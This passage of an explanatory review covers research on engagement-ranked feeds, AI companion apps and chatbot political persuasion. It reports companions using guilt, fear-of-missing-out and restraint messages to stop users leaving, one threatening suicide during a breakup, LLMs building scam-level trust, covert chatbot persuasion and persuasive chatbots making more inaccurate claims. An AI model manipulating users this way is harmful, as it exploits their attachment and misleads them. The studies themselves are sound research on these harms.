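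Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Opinions shifted without any detectable change in party hostility, which suggests that repeated exposure to one side mattered more than increased hostility. The activists' posts may still have been more emotional than the news reports they displaced, and the experiment did not separate the effect of emotional content from that of repeated exposure.

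This asymmetry might explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users chronological feeds, and in other tests they removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five social feeds designed to do good. Over six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. One version promoted curious and compassionate posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from credible sources. Together the five versions reduced an index of party hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. One part of that index, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, fell by about 1.5 degrees. The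 feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms.

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, so calmer feeds do not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms made such changes themselves, partly because their extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people chose to post.

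### Do people want what the feed gives them?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that people choose what to watch, whom to follow and whether to argue with strangers. There is evidence for this. Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations. Milli's participants also wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations).

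For political tweets, the result was the reverse. Participants wanted the algorithm's choices less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though both feeds drew on their own habits and Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. A study of 715 X users in late 2024 suggests a possible cause. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' stated values than posts that matched them. 404 Media reports that replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but people tended to reply to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm seemed to learn heavily from those replies. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

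Someone who cries at a tragedy has usually got what she wanted, and would probably choose to see it again. If she opens X for news of her friends and spends twenty minutes furious at a stranger, she may feel just as much but, on reflection, wish the app had never shown her the post. A company can't distinguish these cases by measuring arousal or viewing time. It has to ask people what they want to see, preferably when they are calm.

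People seem able to say what they want from a feed, even when it differs from what engages them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed would put first. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants built feeds around values they had chosen, and the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds.

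Feeds based on stated preferences can be one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in each participant's feed by whether the participant wanted to see more like them, and the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other party and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other party stayed about as common. When the researchers instead ranked the less hostile tweets higher among those participants wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

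## How do AI companions turn attachment into engagement?

An AI companion holds people's attention by talking to them directly, in a conversation that never has to end, whereas a social feed relies on posts by other people. Many users become attached to their companion, meaning they feel close to it and would be unhappy to lose it. Companies earn money from this attachment through subscriptions, purchases and advertising. In the largest randomised trial, warmer chatbots made people more attached within a month without improving their well-being. Companion apps also keep people talking for longer by sending manipulative messages when they say goodbye. These messages work even on people who started using the chatbot five minutes earlier, so they don't depend on attachment.

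Psychologists use the word "attachment" more strictly. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Other researchers are less cautious. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) counts dependence on "pseudosocial companions" as one of its three types of addiction.

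*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Far more used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than companion apps.

### What builds the attachment

An LLM by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. A companion app seems to remember the user because it saves notes about them and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before it replies. The companion can then ask how Tuesday's job interview went. The app keeps the companion's personality stable in much the same way, with a standing description of its name, history and manner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular companion apps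 in November 2025. Among them, Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities, and Replika shows the companion living in a room that the user can furnish.

When someone confides in a friend, the friend usually confides in return. Companion apps imitate this by having the character reveal something about itself. Replika's companion keeps a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away, and Rauh and colleagues thought some entries were meant to get the user to disclose more. Companions also tend to agree with the user, a habit that training on users' ratings can strengthen. They are always available, and all five apps encouraged regular visits, for example by sending messages first or expressing worry after an absence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the relationship's lack of a natural endpoint among the traits that could cause harm.

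People also grow fond of things they look after. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't alive and cared for it anyway. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) found a similar appeal for care in interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had had romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions claimed to need them, asked endless follow-up questions and moved the relationship along faster than some users wanted. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common these behaviors are.

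The resulting bonds can be strong. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who don't feel that close to their companion have probably stopped using the app, so the finding describes its most devoted users.

It is less clear which features matter most. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those without the feature. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but had little or no effect on most outcomes. The researchers suggest that a warm manner already makes people feel that a chatbot knows them. Memory might matter more after a year than after the month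 they tested.

### How attachment earns money

Several of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested turn the relationship into a game. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. All five apps have their own currency, which users can spend on items for the companion or on better generated content. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, then showed the tester a subscription offer when she tried to read them. Replika displays the companion behind its subscription offers and has it react happily when the user buys it something.

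The testers also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's begged them to stay and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's and Replika's asked them to explain themselves, while HiWaifu's made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away. These were single replies, so they show what the apps can produce but not how often they produce it.

Rauh and colleagues examined the apps' design but had no sales figures, so they could not show which features increase spending. The incentive also depends on how the app makes money. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, so it profits directly from frequent visits. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue, and the company profits instead when users can't bring themselves to cancel.

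### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence on manipulative design concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of six companion apps, followed by three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the audit, the researchers exchanged four messages with a chatbot, sent a natural goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times on each app.

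On five of the apps, 37% of replies to goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, and describing the character physically holding them back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, a mental health and wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. An early version of the paper's abstract gives 37% as the rate for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the figure is 31% when Flourish is included.

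Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. Chai's low rate of replies that pressure users is more surprising, because Chai had earlier trained its chatbots to prolong conversations. Rewarding engagement therefore doesn't always produce such replies, at least not the kinds the researchers counted. The researchers could not tell whether the other companies had instructed their models to reply this way or whether the models had learned to do so in training.

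In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those in the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table comes from that experiment.

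| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you") | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

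The paper reports that manipulative goodbyes raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure counts messages sent after a reply that played on the fear of missing out, and it is so large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The same reply added less than a minute and a half to the time people spent chatting. Much of the extra conversation was people trying to leave. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they were going, and 43% answered politely.

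After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger was associated with more messages but not with more time, which is consistent with people sending short retorts such as "You can't stop me". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. This analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign these feelings and measured them only afterward.

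A further experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence about enjoyment. The fear-of-missing-out reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, but enjoyment was about the same as after a neutral goodbye. The reply worked equally well after a five-minute conversation and a fifteen-minute one. Among these people, who were new to the companion, withholding a piece of information was the most effective tactic and the most openly emotional tactic was the least effective. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, since fifteen minutes is not long enough to form a bond.

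People who read the five tactics found them all more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but only some made them want to quit. The guilt-inducing reply raised the intention to quit by 24 points and the physical-restraint reply raised it by 28, while the fear-of-missing-out reply did not raise it. A company that tested these messages for both engagement and complaints would therefore choose the fear-of-missing-out reply. The version of the study that De Freitas presented in April 2026 adds that people who perceive manipulative intent become less likely to stay because they are curious. But he told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic.

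### Dependence and well-being

A short conversation with an AI companion can ease loneliness. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by the app maker veisund, reports that single sessions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. De Freitas, whose research has also found reductions in loneliness, told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI can provide security and support that make people more resilient. The effects over weeks and months are harder to establish.

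In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a four-week trial they ran for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end of the trial, people who had used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than those who had used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

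The researchers did not assign how long people talked, though, so someone might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was already lonely. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused the drop.

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups give little support to the idea that a more humanlike chatbot makes people dependent. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the expressive voice were slightly less dependent than people who typed. But they also spent longer with it, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and the adjustment could hide any harm the voice caused by keeping them talking.

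Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth directly. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a pattern in those numbers, *v*, that corresponds to seeking a relationship: joking, expressing feelings, claiming personal experiences and showing an interest in the user. They added a multiple of this pattern to the model's internal state, *h*:

*h* + λ*v*

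Setting λ to 0 leaves the model unchanged. Of the five versions, the warmest has λ set to +1 and the coldest has it set to −1. The 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more appealing. Signs of attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with cold ones, and by the end they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but they had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

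Attachment increased with warmth only up to a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, already fairly close to that peak.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder when conversations ended, a pattern they called a signal of dependency. It appeared in 23% of participants, but that figure means little by itself because sorting people by whether two ratings rise or fall will always put some of them in every group. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. When people who had a warm version and discussed emotional topics were compared with people who had a cold version and discussed politics,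 the difference was one more person in every 11. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

A smaller trial also found no overall effect on loneliness. De Freitas's *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

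Studies that follow existing users for longer find worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people who relied on it spent less time with other people. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes research in which the users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to.

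These studies can't rule out the reverse explanation, that unhappy people confide more in companions because they have more to talk about and fewer people who will listen. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. The trials randomly assigned mostly ordinary adults to a few minutes of use a day, so they may have missed harm to isolated people who talk to a companion for hours.

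### When the company changes the companion

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had earlier become too flattering, with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that people described the loss much as they would the death of a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one user who had named his companion Rui and felt that no newer model could replace GPT-4o, writing that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

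A larger analysis compared this episode with Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Among posts about losing a companion, 20% of those by Replika users and 15% of those by ChatGPT users also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably unusually devoted to it. Some of the anger was also about quality, as comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) include complaints that the new model reasoned badly.

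*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying users. A free user who missed her companion would therefore have had to subscribe to get it back. A supplier has this leverage over attached customers because it alone decides whether the companion continues to exist, what it costs and how it behaves, and no competitor sells the same one. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI withdrew the model to sell subscriptions.

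Attached users have some leverage, since their protests changed OpenAI's plans within days. But OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) describes users who were again angry and grieving. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers such loyalty a safety problem, because users may fight to keep a model that its developer has good reason to withdraw.

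### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

Kirk and colleagues' trial provides some evidence that someone who loves a companion will also take its advice about money or politics. Warm versions of the chatbot raised self-reported reliance by 2.7 points out of 100. This measure included acting on the chatbot's advice and using information it provided, but also wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. A modest rise in reliance doesn't show that people changed their minds about a particular question.

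Romance scams are a more alarming case, because scammers build an emotional relationship before asking for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether an LLM could build such a relationship while posing as a human. Participants trusted the LLM more than they trusted human operators, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the humans. Software can therefore do the slow, trust-building part of such a scam. The extra trust may not have caused the extra compliance, because the LLM and the human operators could have differed in other ways, such as how they phrased the request. The result also may not apply to companions whose users know they are talking to an AI.

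*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that familiarity gave a chatbot little power to persuade people covertly. In this field experiment, 3,160 people first used a chatbot for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots secretly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about the policy at the end of the study moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

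The covert campaign mostly failed because people seldom talked about anything related to basic income, so the chatbot had few chances to argue. The open conversation came after people had used the same chatbot for about 12 weeks, and this familiarity may have made the chatbot more persuasive. The experiment had no comparison group of people new to the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the 0.36 came from trust rather than from the arguments.

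## In politics, do emotional appeals work better than facts?

Chatbots change political opinions most when they are told to use facts, and less when they are told to use stories or moral appeals. But in a large experiment that measured whether people would act, by signing real petitions, facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies, although they still produced many extra signatures. These results don't show that facts persuade without emotion, since a fact can also frighten or anger someone.

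Political campaigns have traditionally relied on emotion. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the Washington think tank AEI, describes campaign emails, texts and ads that try to arouse fear, anger, hope and solidarity. It argues that research on chatbots challenges decades of conventional wisdom about what works. Much of that research comes from three large studies led by Kobi Hackenburg of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

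### Eight ways to argue

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

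For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The table compares seven of these sets with the eighth, a basic one, averaged across the experiments. The last column shows how many fact-checkable claims the chatbot made per conversation in the final experiment.

| Instructions | What the chatbot had to do | Opinion change compared with basic (pp) | Claims per conversation |
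|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a compelling story | −0.02 | 6.9 |
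| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

With the basic instructions, chatbots moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the information instructions raised this to 10.6. Even deep canvassing moved opinions by almost 7 points. The differences between strategies are therefore small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

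Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the variation in persuasiveness to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, and each extra claim went with about 0.3 percentage points more opinion change. But the correlation estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99.

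The social norms instructions don't fit this pattern well. In the final experiment, they led to almost three times as many claims as the basic instructions but were 0.9 percentage points less persuasive. Many of those claims were presumably about what other people think, so the content of claims probably matters as well as their number. The information instructions may also suit some models better than others, since other researchers have found that the benefit of such instructions depends heavily on the model.

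Personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave chatbots each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained models on details such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 percentage point. In the hidden-incentive experiment by Shen and colleagues, personal profiles also barely improved LLMs' predictions of belief change.

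### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. They used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn, the method that Chai had used to prolong conversations. This added 2.3 pp for the two open models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, moved opinions by 5.9 pp without the reward model and 9.0 pp with it, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no detectable effect. Commercial models gained only 0.6 pp from the reward model, perhaps because their drafts were too similar.

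With the open models, the reward model selected replies that contained slightly more factual claims, about one extra per conversation, though it could have favoured emotional replies if those had worked better. This supports the claim-density explanation, but the reward model could only choose among drafts that followed the same instructions. If those instructions called for facts, none of the drafts was likely to be an emotional story.

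The methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims as more accurate than inaccurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information instructions and 78% with other instructions. Chatbots that combined the most persuasive methods moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, but 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

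Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. In this research, a "fact" is any checkable statement, true or false, so a voter can change her mind because of facts and end up worse informed.

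### Elections

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

The researchers also tested the chatbot on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. Voters were less divided along party lines on the measure than on the presidential race, so more of them may have been open to argument.

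These chatbots mostly argued politely and with evidence, and telling them to use facts made them more persuasive. Lin and colleagues' more detailed comparison of tactics is weaker evidence, because the chatbots chose many of those tactics themselves in response to each person. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on this work and Hackenburg's first study, says AI persuades effectively, "although not extraordinarily".

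### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion rating on a 100-point scale takes little effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether chatbots could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click a button. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling.

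Chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations, though by less. In the first experiment, participants donated about 8p more of their participation bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The second experiment compared eight strategies:

- **Emotional activation:** arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice.
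- **Anticipated regret:** have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- **Implementation intentions:** help the person plan when, where and how to act.
- **Commitment escalation:** move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge.
- **Identity labelling:** encourage the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values.
- **Issue information:** give facts and evidence about the issue.
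- **Impact information:** give concrete evidence of what one person's action achieves.
- **Combined:** choose freely among all of these.

The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Issue information, the kind of instruction that had worked best for opinions, raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

The paper gives the result for emotional activation only on a chart. The ranking places it between 16.2 and 20.6 pp, along with the results for regret, identity and impact information. The overall average of 19.7 pp implies that these four strategies averaged about 19 pp. Arousing outrage and empathy therefore seems to have worked somewhat better than giving facts about the issue, but no better than helping people make a plan.

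These experiments tested emotion more directly than the earlier ones. Participants' answers about their reactions suggested that each strategy had broadly produced its intended response. The emotional chatbots therefore probably did stir emotion in at least some participants, despite their middling result.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, but did not produce more signatures.

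However, these correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. A correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The ranking of strategies is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random.

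Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. Someone who already believes that farms mistreat mother pigs has less need for evidence. She may need to feel that signing matters, or just to decide to sign now.

Campaigns' traditional emotional messages therefore look less mistaken than AEI suggests. AEI itself says these messages often ask people to donate or sign something, so an experiment on changing opponents' minds is a poor test of them. The petition experiments are a better test, and emotional appeals did reasonably well in them.

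Emotion may also help a message reach people. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes research in which outrage helped petitions spread on social media but did not reliably lead people to sign. Hackenburg's experiments could not measure this effect on reach because the researchers paid participants to have the conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

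Early comparisons found little average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between studies, so this average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

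The meta-analysis covers research available by May 2025 on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of its more recent studies, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbots with standard campaign methods. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message. A human writer can take as long as they like over one message, which removes any advantage the AI gets from speed.

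Studies have disagreed about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In two survey experiments, Argyle and her colleagues (2025) found that interactive or customised messages had little advantage over a generic one. Hackenburg's much larger first study found that conversations moved opinions by about 3 to 3.6 percentage points more than a 200-word message from the same model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used human persuaders with much more skill and a stronger incentive to win. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.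 The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to provide information. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
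| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI, learned how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI wrote much faster than the debaters, producing 294 words in less than a second while they took about 95 seconds to type 54 words per reply. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

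Hackenburg and colleagues again favour claim density as the explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. The 89% applies to differences between groups, not to differences in whether individuals changed their minds.

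The tie with the coached debaters suggests that something besides the number of claims also matters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the debaters must have made only four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers estimated that humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI, although this difference could be due to chance. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or people may have responded to something human in the debaters' writing.

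Restricting the chatbot to 55 words left it less room for sympathy as well as for facts. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by more than 6 points each.

The human persuaders reported that in 71% of their conversations, they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies and may have used stories with people who seemed unlikely to listen to evidence.

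In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is close to the "impact information" strategy in the petition experiments. The experiment tested no other AI strategy, so the result does not show that these facts raise more money than an emotional appeal would. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, though they were mostly used to talking to them.

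### How long the effects last

In Hackenburg's first study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the expert contest, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

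The effect on donations also disappeared. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

A lead of 1.5 percentage points over humans after several months is much less impressive than the initial lead. But a campaign may not need the change in opinion to last if it reaches a voter the day before an election, or gets her signature and email address during the conversation. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, but these experiments did not test that. The lasting part of the effect makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to do so again months later.

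All the AI persuaders in the opinion experiments had instructions to use information, so the follow-up can't show whether the effects of a frightening or moving conversation would have lasted longer.

### Do facts beat feelings?

Hackenburg's first study is the main evidence that facts persuade people better than emotional appeals, but none of its eight instructions told the chatbot to make people afraid, angry or hopeful. Storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing are the closest to emotional appeals, and each changes several things at once. Deep canvassing did poorly, which could mean that listening doesn't persuade people, or only that a chatbot that spends half the conversation asking about someone's views has less time to argue.

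Prompting an LLM to be emotional or rational is also an unreliable way to separate emotion from reasoning. For *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 12 LLMs for emotional or rational arguments on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, then counted different kinds of words in the replies. As expected, the emotional arguments contained more words about anxiety and sadness. But they also contained more words associated with thinking and insight, and the rational arguments contained more angry words. Word counts are a crude measure, and the researchers did not test whether the arguments persuaded anyone. Still, an experiment that compares an "emotional" prompt with a "rational" one may be comparing two different mixtures of emotion and reasoning.

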